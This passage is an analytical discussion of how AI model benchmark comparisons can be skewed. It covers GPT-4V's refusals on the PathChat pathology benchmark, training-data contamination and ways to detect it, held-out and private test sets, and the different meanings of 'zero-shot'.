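A commercial model may also refuse to answer questions about medical images. *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to show how much such refusals can matter. It describes PathChat, a model that answers questions about microscope images of human tissue. The team, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, combined an image encoder trained on pathology slides with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model, and trained the result on about 457,000 pathology instructions.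 It then compared PathChat with two open models and with GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, on its own benchmark, PathQABench.

The multiple-choice part of PathQABench has 105 items. Each shows part of a tissue slide, selected by a pathologist, and the model must choose the most probable of ten diagnoses. The team took 52 slides from a public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and 53 from the hospital. GPT-4V got only the 52 public items, because sending the others to OpenAI's servers could have broken the hospital's rules on patient data. This halved the size of the comparison but probably did not favor PathChat, which scored 78.8% on the public items and 77.4% on the private ones.

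The settings were nearly identical for every model. Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding where they could, but GPT-4V's API did not offer it, so they kept OpenAI's default settings. They allowed every model up to 1,024 tokens per answer and used each open model's own software to prepare the images. PathChat's software shrank them to 448 by 448 pixels, about 14% of the pixels in a median-sized image, so unusually sharp images do not explain its results. The team ran GPT-4V in February 2024, using the newest version with vision at the time. When GPT-4V refused a question, they sent it again, for up to three attempts in total.

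### What the refusals did to the score

In the first test, the models saw only the image and the question. Even with three attempts, GPT-4V answered 28 of the 52 questions. To the other 24, it replied that it could not interpret pathology images and recommended a medical professional. The team counted refusals as wrong answers, so GPT-4V scored 25.0% against PathChat's 78.8%, a gap of 53.8 points. The team also published scores for the 28 questions GPT-4V answered, on which PathChat led by 32.2 points.

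Turning the percentages back into counts shows where the lead came from.

| Items | PathChat correct | GPT-4V correct | Lead in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52 | 41 (78.8%) | 13 (25.0%) | 28 |
| 28 that GPT-4V answered | 22 (78.6%) | 13 (46.4%) | 9 |
| 24 that GPT-4V refused | 19 (79.2%) | 0 | 19 |

About two-thirds of the lead, 19 items out of 28, came from questions that GPT-4V refused. Counting refusals as errors made sense for a hospital choosing between the two products in early 2024, because a refusal doesn't help with a diagnosis. But the refusals probably came from OpenAI's safeguards for medical images, so the 28 answered items are the place to start when judging which model was better at reading tissue.

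Those 28 items give only a rough estimate. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the lead is

√(0.786 × 0.214/28 + 0.464 × 0.536/28) = 0.122

or 12.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 56 points. The paired formula from the first section needs the counts *b* (solved only by PathChat) and *c* (solved only by GPT-4V), but the published totals give only their difference, which is 9. If GPT-4V solved nothing that PathChat missed, then *b* = 9 and *c* = 0, and the interval is about 15 to 49 points. If it solved all six items that PathChat missed, then *b* = 15 and *c* = 6, and the interval is about 2 to 62. The team's own paired test gave *p* = 0.014. PathChat was very probably better on items of this kind, but the data are compatible with both a small advantage and an enormous one.

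The 28 items are also not a random sample of the 52, because they are the ones GPT-4V did not refuse. If it tended to refuse images it had trouble interpreting, the remaining items were easier for it, and 46.4% is too high an estimate for the full set. If the safeguards were most likely to block images that obviously showed disease, they may have removed items that GPT-4V would have got right.

The other models' scores provide a partial check on whether the refused items were harder. *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* gives their scores on both sets in supplementary tables, so one can work out the results on the refused items. PathChat did equally well on refused and answered items. LLaVA 1.5, an open general-purpose model, solved 7 of the 24 refused items and 8 of the 28 answered ones, nearly the same rate. LLaVA-Med, a biomedical model, solved 4 refused items and 2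 answered ones. The refused items therefore don't seem to have been harder in general, though they could still have been harder for GPT-4V.

Refusals cannot account for all of PathChat's lead on these 52 questions. If GPT-4V had answered all 24 refused questions correctly, it would have had 37 correct answers, four fewer than PathChat. If it had answered them with the same 46.4% accuracy as the others, it would have had about 24, and PathChat would have led by roughly 32 percentage points.

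The team could also have reworded the questions GPT-4V refused, for instance by explaining that the images were anonymous and the answers were for research. An equal chance might require that, but GPT-4V would then have had a different prompt from the other models, and the team would have had to decide how much effort to put into getting it to answer.

### Adding clinical information

The second test used the same items but added a short note on the patient's age, sex, symptoms and, where relevant, scans. A pathologist had written each note with the correct diagnosis in mind. GPT-4V now answered 47 of the 52 questions and got 33 right (63.5%), up from 13. PathChat got 47 right (90.4%), up from 41.

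PathChat led GPT-4V by 26.9 points on all 52 items. On the items that GPT-4V answered, PathChat had 43 correct and GPT-4V 33, a lead of 21.3 points. Refusals account for only 4 of the 14 items by which PathChat led overall, so this test is better than the image-only one for comparing ability. The 95% interval for the 21.3-point lead is still wide, at about 6 to 37 points if the scores are independent. An earlier, smaller version of the study had similar refusals. *A Foundational Multimodal Vision Language AI Assistant for Human Pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4V answered 12 of 23 public items from the image alone and all 23 with clinical information.

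### What the pathologists preferred

Choosing from ten diagnoses is a narrow task, so the team also wrote 260 open-ended questions about the 52 public cases. Seven pathologists ranked all four models' answers to each question, which were shuffled and did not show which model had written them. Against GPT-4V, PathChat had a median win rate of 56.5% and a median loss rate of 22.3%, with ties making up the rest. Its net win rate (wins minus losses) was about 34 points.

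GPT-4V refused 38 of these questions, and the pathologists ranked its refusals like any other answer, although a refusal is recognizable even when the model's name is hidden. Without those 38 questions, the medians were 53.2% and 25.2%, for a net win rate of 28 points. The pathologists also differed a good deal. One preferred PathChat by only 49.2% to 45.0% on the full set, and preferred GPT-4V by 50.5% to 43.2% on the questions GPT-4V answered. The other six favoured PathChat on both sets.

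Two pathologists also marked each answer right or wrong, again without knowing which model had written it. After discussion, they agreed on how to mark every model's answer for 235 questions. PathChat answered 78.7% of these correctly and GPT-4V 52.3%, but the results varied greatly by question type. A question could belong to more than one type.

| Type of question | Questions | PathChat | GPT-4V |
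|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy: describing and grading tissue | 101 | 73.3% | 22.8% |
| Diagnosis | 79 | 78.5% | 31.6% |
| Clinical: risk factors, prognosis, treatment | 61 | 80.3% | 88.5% |
| Ancillary testing: which further tests to run | 76 | 80.3% | 89.5% |

GPT-4V scored higher on clinical questions and ancillary testing, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.29 and 0.15). Lu and colleagues point out that such questions often don't require looking at the image. They treat microscopy and diagnosis as the main indicators, which is reasonable for a model meant to read slides. But the overall lead of 26 points depends on the mix of questions, which the team chose. More questions about treatment would have made the lead smaller.

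The refusals followed the same division. Among all 260 questions, GPT-4V refused 31 of 109 on microscopy and 13 of 87 on diagnosis, but only 4 of 68 clinical questions and 1 of 87 on ancillary testing. This is further evidence that the answered questions are not a random sample. However, refusals explain little of the gap in microscopy, because on the microscopy questions GPT-4V answered, it scored 30.6% and PathChat scored 76.4%.

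### PathChat+ and newer commercial models

Commercial models soon did much better on this benchmark. Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues (2025) introduced a successor, PathChat+, in *Evidence-based diagnostic reasoning with multi-agent copilot for human pathology* and tested it on the multiple-choice items with clinical information. This time the commercial models answered all 105 items, including the 53 from the hospital.

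| Model | Correct, of 105 items |
|---|---|
| PathChat+ | 93.3% |
| PathChat | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% |

The original PathChat had led GPT-4V by 27 points on the public items. Its lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash was less than 9 points, with an interval of about −1 to 18 if the scores are independent. PathChat+ led Gemini by 12.4 points (*p* = 0.011), and by 9.0 points across 9,618 questions on PathMMU, a public pathology test by another team. The gap was much wider on the developers' own DDxBench, where models had to name a diagnosis from several images without answer options. PathChat+ gave the right primary diagnosis in 80.0% of the 150 cases, and Gemini in 46.7%.

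The multiple-choice test may also have been unfair, even though every model received the same instructions. Chen and colleagues told the models to answer directly with the letter of an option, which discourages them from reasoning first. That may suit PathChat+, which was trained on about 78,000 multiple-choice examples, better than a general-purpose model. The team also left o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, out of the comparison, although they used it to direct a separate system that examines whole slides. That system diagnosed 80.0% of the DDxBench cases correctly with o1 and 72.0% with GPT-4o, but the difference was not statistically significant.

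*DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger comparison, collected 300 cases from six countries and tested PathChat+, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31 pathologists on them. Three of the co-authors had worked on PathChat+, so the comparison is not fully neutral, but most of the others work at institutions with no part in that model. PathChat+ showed no statistically significant difference from expert pathologists on four of six tasks, Gemini on two and GPT-5 on one. These results do not show that the models matched the experts, who reviewed only 115 of the cases.

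The size of PathChat+'s lead depended heavily on the rival. In naming the organ or tissue, it scored 7.1% higher than Gemini and 80.6% higher than GPT-5. PathChat+ was also the only model with missing answers on this task. In 36 cases, it named no tissue and responded that the image showed no normal tissue to identify. Gemini called 8.9% of malignant growths benign, compared with 10.8% for PathChat+ and 33.5% for GPT-5. Gemini also called 19.6% of benign growths malignant, compared with 16.1% for PathChat+.

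These results may not extend to other specialist models. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) reports that pathology-specific training produced inconsistent gains when models worked with images.

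## Contamination and held-out test sets

A comparison is unfair if one model has already trained on the test, even when both models get the same prompts and settings. The hospital cases that PathChat's developers at first withheld from OpenAI were unusual because no commercial model is likely to have seen them. For most benchmarks, outsiders cannot tell whether a closed model has trained on the items, and even its developers are sometimes unsure.

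### How test items get into training data

A benchmark item might pair a picture of a rainfall chart with the question "What was the highest monthly rainfall in the chart?" and the answer "212 millimetres". If the picture appears in training data with only a caption or a different question, it helps a model only if that text gives the figure. If the question and answer appear without the picture, for instance in a file of benchmark answers, a model could answer from memory without looking at the chart. The risk is greatest when all three appear together. A reworded question or a redrawn chart also counts as contamination, because it can give away the answer without being an exact copy.

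A vision-language model can also inherit contamination from the language model it is built on. Developers usually attach an image encoder to an existing language model and then train the combination on images and text. If the language model memorised test questions during its text-only training, the combined model may retain them. The language model often comes from another company, so the vision-language model's developers may be unable to search its training data.

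Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, call contamination "unimodal" when the question, with or without its answer, appears in the language model's text-only training data. They call it "cross-modal" when the image and question appear together in the later image-and-text data. They conclude that some contamination in existing models comes from the text-only stage.

For open models, researchers can look for overlap directly. In *LMMs-Eval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the training data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with more than 20 benchmarks. They converted each image into a sequence of 32 codes and looked for eight matching codes in a row, or about a quarter of the picture. They found identical images, similar images, and questions with the same structure about different images. More than 20% of some benchmarks, including ChartQA (questions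 about charts) and VQAv2 (questions about photographs), overlapped with the training data. LLaVA's developers had used these benchmarks' official training sets, which is legitimate but means that the model was trained on very similar material.

### The arithmetic of inflation

Let *c* be the share of test items that a model has seen, *a* its accuracy on unseen items and *m* its accuracy on seen ones. Then

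observed score = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cm*

If a model has seen 20% of the items (*c*) and answers 95% of those correctly (*m*) but only 60% of the unseen ones (*a*), it scores 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%. Contamination has inflated its score by *c*(*m* − *a*), or 7 points. A rival that had seen none of the items and scored 65% would appear 2 points worse, although it was 5 points better on unseen items.

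Contamination still distorts the comparison when both models have seen the same items. With *c* = 0.2 and *m* = 95% for both, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 67%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 83%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 because the stronger model would have solved more of the seen items anyway.

Readers can also use the formula to calculate how much contamination would explain a lead. With *a* at 60% and *m* at 95%, a 5-point lead would disappear if the leading model had seen 5/35 of the items, or about 14%, which is about 29 items on a 200-item benchmark. The calculation assumes that seen and unseen items are equally hard, which may be wrong if the items that leak are mostly old and well known.

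### Searching for matches in the training data

Developers can search their own training data for test items, but not a closed rival's. On a public benchmark, this tends to put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they remove the test items from their own data while the rival may have trained on them. If their model still wins, the result is more convincing. On an unpublished in-house benchmark, the rival has probably not seen the items, so contamination is a greater concern for the developers' own model, especially if the items and the training data came from the same collection.

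DatologyAI's *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes in unusual detail a procedure for finding test items in training data. DatologyAI curates training data and wanted to show that better data alone improves a model, so it had to rule out leaked test items as the explanation. Its procedure removes a training sample only if both the image and the text match a test item.

Searching the training data for matching images alone would remove samples that don't contain the test answer, because different datasets often reuse the same image with new questions. Searching for matching text alone would also remove too many samples, because a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated charts.

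In the first stage, a vision model called DINOv2 converts every image into a list of numbers, and the program measures how closely the lists agree. Training samples with a similarity of at least 0.95 to some test image go on to the second stage. There, the program joins each test question to its answer and splits the result into overlapping sequences of four words. If *N*(test) is the set of sequences from a test item and *N*(train) the set from a training sample, the containment score is

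*C* = |*N*(test) ∩ *N*(train)| / |*N*(test)|

or the share of the test item's sequences that also occur in the training sample. The program removes the sample if *C* is at least 0.8. It compares the sample's text with every test item, not only the one with the most similar image, because several test questions may share an image.

The rainfall item's question and answer total 11 words, which form eight four-word sequences. A training sample with the same question but the wrong answer, "187 millimetres", contains six of them, so *C* = 0.75 and the program keeps the sample. If the right answer directly follows the question, all eight match and the program removes the sample. *C* is the number of matches divided by the number of sequences in the test item, so a long explanation around the copied item does not lower it.

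However, an explanation between the question and the answer lowers *C* to 0.75, because the two sequences that span the join disappear. A real leak then goes undetected at the default threshold. DatologyAI partly deals with such problems by tuning the threshold for individual benchmarks, using a language model to check a sample of the matches. For benchmarks with almost no usable text, such as those that ask a model to locate an object, it relies on the image alone and requires a similarity of at least 0.995.

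The procedure removed 0.19% of the training data for overlapping with one or more of 62 benchmarks. In a collection of ten million samples, that would be 19,000 samples, enough to cover several small benchmarks completely. To estimate *c*, readers need to know how many test items had a match, which this percentage doesn't show. DatologyAI also acknowledges that the procedure cannot remove anything the underlying language model had already memorised.

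### Looking for signs of memorisation

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) sorts detection methods by the access they need. Some need the training data or the model's internals, others need the probabilities the model assigns to words, and the rest use only its answers. Outsiders who test a closed model usually have to rely on its answers.

Song and colleagues' MM-Detect belongs to this last group. For multiple-choice items, it shuffles the options so that the correct one changes position, and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. A model that has memorised the original order should do worse. For captions, MM-Detect hides key words and has the model fill them in, then repeats the test with the caption translated into Chinese and back. A model that can complete only the original wording was probably trained on it.

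The team tested the method by deliberately contaminating LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,340 test items from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The clean model scored 61.4% with the original order and 61.5% after shuffling. Three contaminated versions averaged 70.4% with the original order and 67.4% after shuffling. Shuffling therefore exposed the contamination, but it removed only 3 of the 9 points gained, so the fall in accuracy is a poor measure of contamination's effect.

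Song and colleagues then applied MM-Detect to 12 models, including three closed ones, and concluded that closed models were more contaminated. Their clearest example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training items, which they classify as severe contamination, and 2.4 points on its test items, which they classify as partial. They classify falls between 0.2 and 1.6 points as minor.

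Some of these categories are finer than the data can support. When the team shuffled the answer options in 2,000 ScienceQA training items, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from right to wrong on 12.7% of the items and from wrong to right on 11.6%, a net fall of 1.1 points. The paired formula from the first section gives this fall a standard error of 1.1 points, so the fall labelled "minor" contamination could easily be chance. If Claude's answers changed about as often, its fall was nearly five standard errors on the training items and just under two on the test items. Only the fall on the training items is strong evidence that the original order mattered. Even that fall may not be due to memory, because a model that prefers the first option would also lose points if the correct answer originally came first more often. The training items were also published for people to train on.

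A second method changes the picture instead of the options. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, start with a photograph of, say, a road sign with a speed limit of 35. They randomly choose another option, such as 45, and have GPT-4o describe a version of the scene in which that option is correct. An image generator then redraws the photograph from this description while keeping its outlines, and people discard any result without a clear answer. A model that can read the sign should get the new item right, while one that memorised the original may repeat the old answer.

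The team trained two open models on the test items of MMStar, a benchmark designed so that every question requires the image, and compared them with copies that had not been trained on those items.

| Model | Passes over the test items | Original items | Altered items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3 | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0 | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
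| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

The clean models scored higher on the altered items, which tend to show the important detail more clearly, than on the originals, and the contaminated models scored lower. Park and colleagues therefore treat any drop in score as a sign of contamination, so testers don't need a clean copy of the model for comparison. The method also worked when the team trained the models on questions reworded to share little text with the originals. LLaVA's score on the original items then rose to 62.4%, and a search for matching text would probably have missed the cause.

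These tests used models that had seen every item. If a model has seen only a share *c* of the items, and its results on seen and unseen items match those of the contaminated and clean models in the table, the expected change for LLaVA is 31.5(1 − *c*) − 13.7*c* points. This is negative only if *c* is above 70%, and for Qwen2-VL the threshold is 27%. A model that had seen a fifth of the benchmark would pass in both cases, even though that exposure could add 7 points to its score. The calculation is crude, since training on some items can also affect results on others, but it suggests that passing this test is weak evidence of a clean model.

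The signal of contamination was also faint in the experiment closest to how a commercial model might be exposed to test items. Park and colleagues mixed another benchmark, RealWorldQA, into 665,000 training examples and trained LLaVA on the mixture once. Its accuracy fell from 51.8% on the original items to 50.0% on the altered ones, a difference of 8 items out of 440. A clean version, trained without the RealWorldQA items, scored 4.3 points higher on the altered items than on the originals, but testers of a closed model would have no clean version to compare. The leaked items also did not raise LLaVA's score on the originals, where the clean version scored 52.1%.

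The method also works only if the question depends on the image, and image generators still struggle with text and complicated shapes. The team had to discard more than 40% of RealWorldQA's items and about two-thirds of MMStar's. Occasionally, the new picture differs so much from the original that it no longer triggers the memorised answer. Still, the earlier methods the team tried did worse, and the team considers option shuffling unreliable for vision-language models. Of the two methods, altering images is better for testing a commercial rival, provided that readers give more weight to a fall in accuracy than to the lack of one.

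### What exposure does to a score

Finding that a model has seen a test item does not show how much this helped it. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026), who was not involved in the Chatbot Arena study, measured the effect experimentally on two open language models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The tasks involve database queries and short Python programs, with no images. Each task has a missing value and four options, and a private list determines which option is correct. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, because nothing in the task indicates the answer.

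For each model and type of task, Singh trained two add-ons, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. One learned the answers to half of the tasks and the other learned the rest, with each training record repeated 32 times. Every task therefore has one score from the add-on that saw its answer and one from the add-on that did not, which rules out easier tasks as the reason for any difference. Across 2,048 tasks, seeing the answers in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. All four 95% intervals excluded zero. Rewording the tasks barely changed the effect, and it remained between 2.8 and 5.6 points after Singh renamed the database columns or data fields.

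*LeakScale* cannot detect contamination in a commercial model, because it needs control over the training. It also measures the effect of deliberate exposure late in training, which may differ from the effect of a benchmark scattered across the web. It used only one add-on for each half of the tasks. But together with the other two experiments, it gives some idea of how large *m* can be. The last column of this table applies the formula to a model that has seen a fifth of the items.

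| Experiment | Not exposed (*a*) | Exposed (*m*) | Inflation if *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: Qwen2-VL-7B, MMStar | 62.0% | 99.0% | 7.4 points |
| Park and colleagues: LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMStar | 37.8% | 50.7% | 2.6 points |
| Song and colleagues: LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 61.4% | 70.4% | 1.8 points |
| Singh: Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 2.1 points |
| Singh: Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.6 points |

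An *m* of 95% is therefore possible but far from typical. Qwen2-VL learned the test almost perfectly in three passes, while LLaVA, a model of similar size, got half of the same items wrong. A reader who knew only *c* could not predict the inflation to within several points. Both numbers are unknown for a closed model, so it makes more sense to test it on items it cannot have seen.

### What to hold out

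A held-out set consists of items that developers keep out of training and tuning. How well it works depends on what they hold out.

The simplest method is to hold out individual items at random. This prevents the model from memorising the answers but leaves similar items in the training data. If a hospital has ten images from each patient, a random split will put images from most patients in both sets, and a model can do well by recognising a patient's tissue. The same problem arises with documents when pages from one report end up in both sets. Even without shared images, training on other items from the same benchmark can help. When Song and colleagues added 2,000 of ScienceQA's official training items to LLaVA's training data, its score on the test items rose from 61.4% to 64.3%, though chance could account for part of that gain.

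Holding out whole patients, documents or websites keeps these closely related examples from appearing in both the training and test sets. The model may still benefit from training on one hospital's slide stains or one company's invoice layouts, and only holding out entire institutions tests whether its ability carries over to new ones. The *DALPHIN* comparison of pathology models, which uses cases from six countries, comes closer to this test than a benchmark from a single hospital.

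Developers can also hold out test data by date, using only material that appeared after training ended. This is the only one of these methods that an outsider can apply to a closed model, if the owner truthfully states when its training data end. It works less well when new material repeats old material. For example, a photograph uploaded last week may be ten years old, and this year's annual report may reuse most of last year's text.

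When developers compare their model with a commercial rival on random pages held out from their own archive, their model has trained on neighbouring pages and the rival has not, so part of any lead may come from familiarity with the archive. That advantage is real and useful to users who will work with the same archive. If the developers claim that their model is better at reading documents in general, they should hold out whole sources or institutions.

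### Private, gated and renewed sets

Developers can keep a held-out set private, publish the questions but guard the answers, or keep replacing the items.

With a gated set, anyone can download the images and questions, but the organisers keep the answers and score submissions themselves. DocVQA and InfographicVQA work this way, and ByteDance obtained its scores on both by uploading its model's answers to their official leaderboards. Gating prevents accidental training on the official answers, but a company can still pay people to answer the public questions and train on the results, and a team allowed many submissions can tune its model to the score.

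ByteDance's internal suite is an example of a private set. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, it has more than 12,000 items in over 100 tasks. ByteDance chose images from outside the public web where possible. It removes duplicates and periodically replaces task types and data sources to prevent overfitting. In April 2025, it tested its own model and four commercial rivals on the suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 61.6. Seed1.5-VL scored 59.3, OpenAI's o4-mini 55.4 and o1 54.0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.6.

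ByteDance gains some credibility by reporting that its model came second to Gemini on its own private test. But the suite is not strictly held out, because ByteDance also uses it during development to find weaknesses and decide what to improve next, which may have fitted the model to the test. The second-place result suggests that any such effect was too small to put Seed1.5-VL ahead of Gemini. It is weaker evidence about the model's lead over the other three models.

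The suite includes an out-of-distribution category, meaning tasks unlike those in the training data, such as matching satellite images, ordering comic panels and solving mazes. Seed1.5-VL came first here with 44.1, against 43.1 for Gemini and 42.3 for o1. Even if the category had 2,000 items, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 1.6 points, treating the scores as independent, so a one-point lead would be well within chance. It is also hard to establish that the tasks were out-of-distribution for the rivals, since ByteDance cannot know what Google and OpenAI trained on. This is not certain for Seed1.5-VL either. The mazes may have been new to it, but its later training included visual puzzles and games that ByteDance had generated.

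Renewed test sets rely on new items rather than secrecy to avoid contamination. Zhang and colleagues built an early one from the websites of more than 60 news outlets and from online forums. *LiveXiv* (2024), which presents a similar benchmark based on new scientific papers, points out that people had to check Zhang and colleagues' questions by hand, which limits how far that test set can grow.

*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automated this step as well. It is designed to renew MMBench, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about images. The software searches for recently uploaded images that resemble those in the original test, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write a question, an answer and a plan for finding the answer. Separate tools then carry out the plan, for example by detecting objects or reading text. A language model without access to the image derives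 an answer from the tools' output, and the software keeps the item only if this matches the answer written with the question. An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30, and the first one produced 5,900 items.

When people checked random samples, 96.06% of the answers were correct. That is good for $30, but it implies roughly 230 wrong answers in the whole set. Liu and colleagues tested six open models, and the best two, Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL, differed by 0.06 points, or about four items. The six models ranked similarly on the old and new versions, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be an identical order. For individual abilities, the correlation was only 0.43.

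The ranking also depended on which models helped build the test. Qwen3-VL came third on the main version, with 80.4%. When the team replaced the GPT models in its pipeline with Qwen3 models, Qwen3-VL came first with 82.5%, and the previous leader dropped to third. This is a single case, and the two versions contain different items, but it fits the earlier finding that models can do better on tests they wrote. Anyone using MMBench-Live to compare a model with GPT or Gemini should check for the same effect.

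Liu and colleagues looked for memorisation by comparing Qwen2.5-VL's confidence on original and reworded questions. A model that has memorised a question should be less confident when the wording changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-VL's confidence fell by an average of 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on MMBench-Live, and both falls were statistically significant. However, it cannot have memorised the MMBench-Live questions, because it came out before GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the models that wrote them. About half of the fall on MMBench may therefore have another cause. The rest is consistent with some contamination of MMBench, but the team tested only one model this way, and the method can't detect leaked images.

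### Who holds the held-out set

A private test set protects a comparison only if the people who hold it have no reason to misuse it. The best-known dispute about this concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research company Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write. OpenAI cited o3's results on these problems when it announced the model at the end of 2024. The problems contain no images, but developers of multimodal models could make the same arrangement.

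In *The Benchmark Trap*, a critique of benchmarking culture, Branford and Kraft (2026) report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath under an agreement to keep the funding quiet until o3's release. They add that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. In their view, such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

That goes further than the facts they describe, which include no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Funding a benchmark is not improper in itself, and difficult problems are expensive to commission. The secrecy was a more serious fault, because readers of the o3 announcement had no reason to ask what access OpenAI had. A promise not to train on the problems would also have allowed other uses, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores. Readers could have judged the result for themselves from a public statement of who paid, who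 could see the problems and answers, and what they were allowed to do with them. A written agreement would have helped too, although an outsider could not have verified that either company kept to it.

Wohnig and colleagues argue that keeping a benchmark private may reduce contamination, but it gives the curator sole control over the items, the scoring and who may take the test, so the public has to trust the curator instead of the model's developer. On a private in-house benchmark, the curator and the developer are the same company, and readers cannot check whether the items are sound, whether they suit the developer's model, or whether they leaked into its training data.

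Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a system in which a community of reviewers would write secret items and run every model in the same sealed environment. Before a test, the reviewers would publish a hash of each item, a short code computed from its contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so anyone who later sees the item can confirm that nobody altered it after the results came in. In every round, the organisers would permanently retire some items from scoring and release them for inspection.

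Developers could adopt parts of this for an in-house benchmark with little effort. If they published hashes of the items in advance and committed to the full list, they could not quietly drop or rewrite items after seeing the scores. Releasing retired items would let outsiders judge the test's quality, though with some delay. Neither measure proves that the developers kept the items out of their own training data, which would require someone else to hold the items until the model is final.

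### Sending private items to a commercial model

Testing a closed rival exposes even a carefully guarded test set, because the rival's owner receives every image and question on its servers. ByteDance collected its rivals' results on the internal suite through their APIs, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received those items. An owner's terms of service determine whether it may store such data or train on them, but outsiders can't easily check that it follows those terms. Cheng and colleagues list exposure after release as one route of contamination.

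Sending test items to a rival's model cannot affect the current comparison, because the version being tested has already finished training. It could help the rival's next version, which would make a second comparison on the same items unfair to the benchmark's developers. The request normally contains the image and question but not the reference answer. However, developers who use a commercial model to grade answers usually send the reference answer too, which gives the grader's owner the complete item.

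Developers can ask the rival model's owner for a contract that forbids storing the test items or training on them, or they can split the test set and send only one part in each round. NIST's sequestered tests avoid the problem because the data stay with NIST, but a closed model's owner may refuse to take part in such a test, especially if a competitor runs it. If the owner refuses, it is safest to assume that any item sent through the API is no longer held out and that the next comparison needs new items.

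## What "zero-shot" claims mean

Researchers use "zero-shot" in at least three senses, and only the oldest excludes training on the kind of thing a benchmark item shows. Developers can therefore describe a model's score as "zero-shot" when the model has seen none of the benchmark's items but thousands that closely resemble them.

### Three senses of the term

In older research on image recognition, zero-shot learning meant recognising categories that were absent from training. A program might learn from labelled photographs of horses, tigers and other animals, together with a list of each animal's attributes, such as hooves or stripes. For zebras it would get only the list. Given a photograph of a zebra, it would predict which attributes the photograph showed and choose the animal whose list matched best.

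Xian, Lampert and colleagues pointed out in *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) that many published results broke this rule by accident. Researchers usually converted each photograph into a list of numbers using a network that had already learned 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of the supposedly unseen categories were among those 1,000, including 6 of the 10 test categories in Animals with Attributes, one of the field's most popular datasets. Xian and colleagues proposed new test sets without such categories, and every method did worse on them. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports the same pattern for another method.

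OpenAI's researchers later gave the term a broader meaning. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a zebra", and picks the closest match. The team called this zero-shot because CLIP had not trained on the datasets it was tested on. It scored 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

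However, CLIP's training data almost certainly included images of zebras. To collect the data, the team searched for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The queries covered every entry in WordNet, the lexical database that ImageNet takes its categories from.

The third sense, from work on language models, concerns only the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The paper acknowledges that the term "zero-shot transfer" is ambiguous. Its labels do not specify whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

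Suppose a benchmark of aquarium photographs includes a picture of an axolotl with the question "Which animal is this?" The table shows which models would count as zero-shot on this item in each sense.

| Model | Category absent from training images | Dataset absent from training | No worked example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the benchmark's photographs of other animals and a written description of axolotls | Yes | No | Yes |
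| Trained on captioned web images, including axolotls | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same web-trained model, with five worked examples in its prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Trained on the benchmark's own training photographs of axolotls | No | No | Yes |

The last model's developers can still call it zero-shot under GPT-3's definition, even though it has had every kind of preparation except seeing the test item.

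Nobody can establish that a commercial model's result is zero-shot in the oldest sense, partly because the model's training data is secret. Another obstacle, which Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench*, is that web-scale data has no fixed list of categories against which to check whether one is missing.

### CLIP's overlap analysis

Radford and colleagues checked whether test images had ended up in CLIP's training data. For each of 35 datasets, they used a duplicate detector to find test images that very closely resembled a training image, and treated the rest as clean. They subtracted CLIP's accuracy on the clean images from its accuracy on the full test set. In the notation of the previous section, this difference is *c*(*m* − *a*), the inflation due to contamination.

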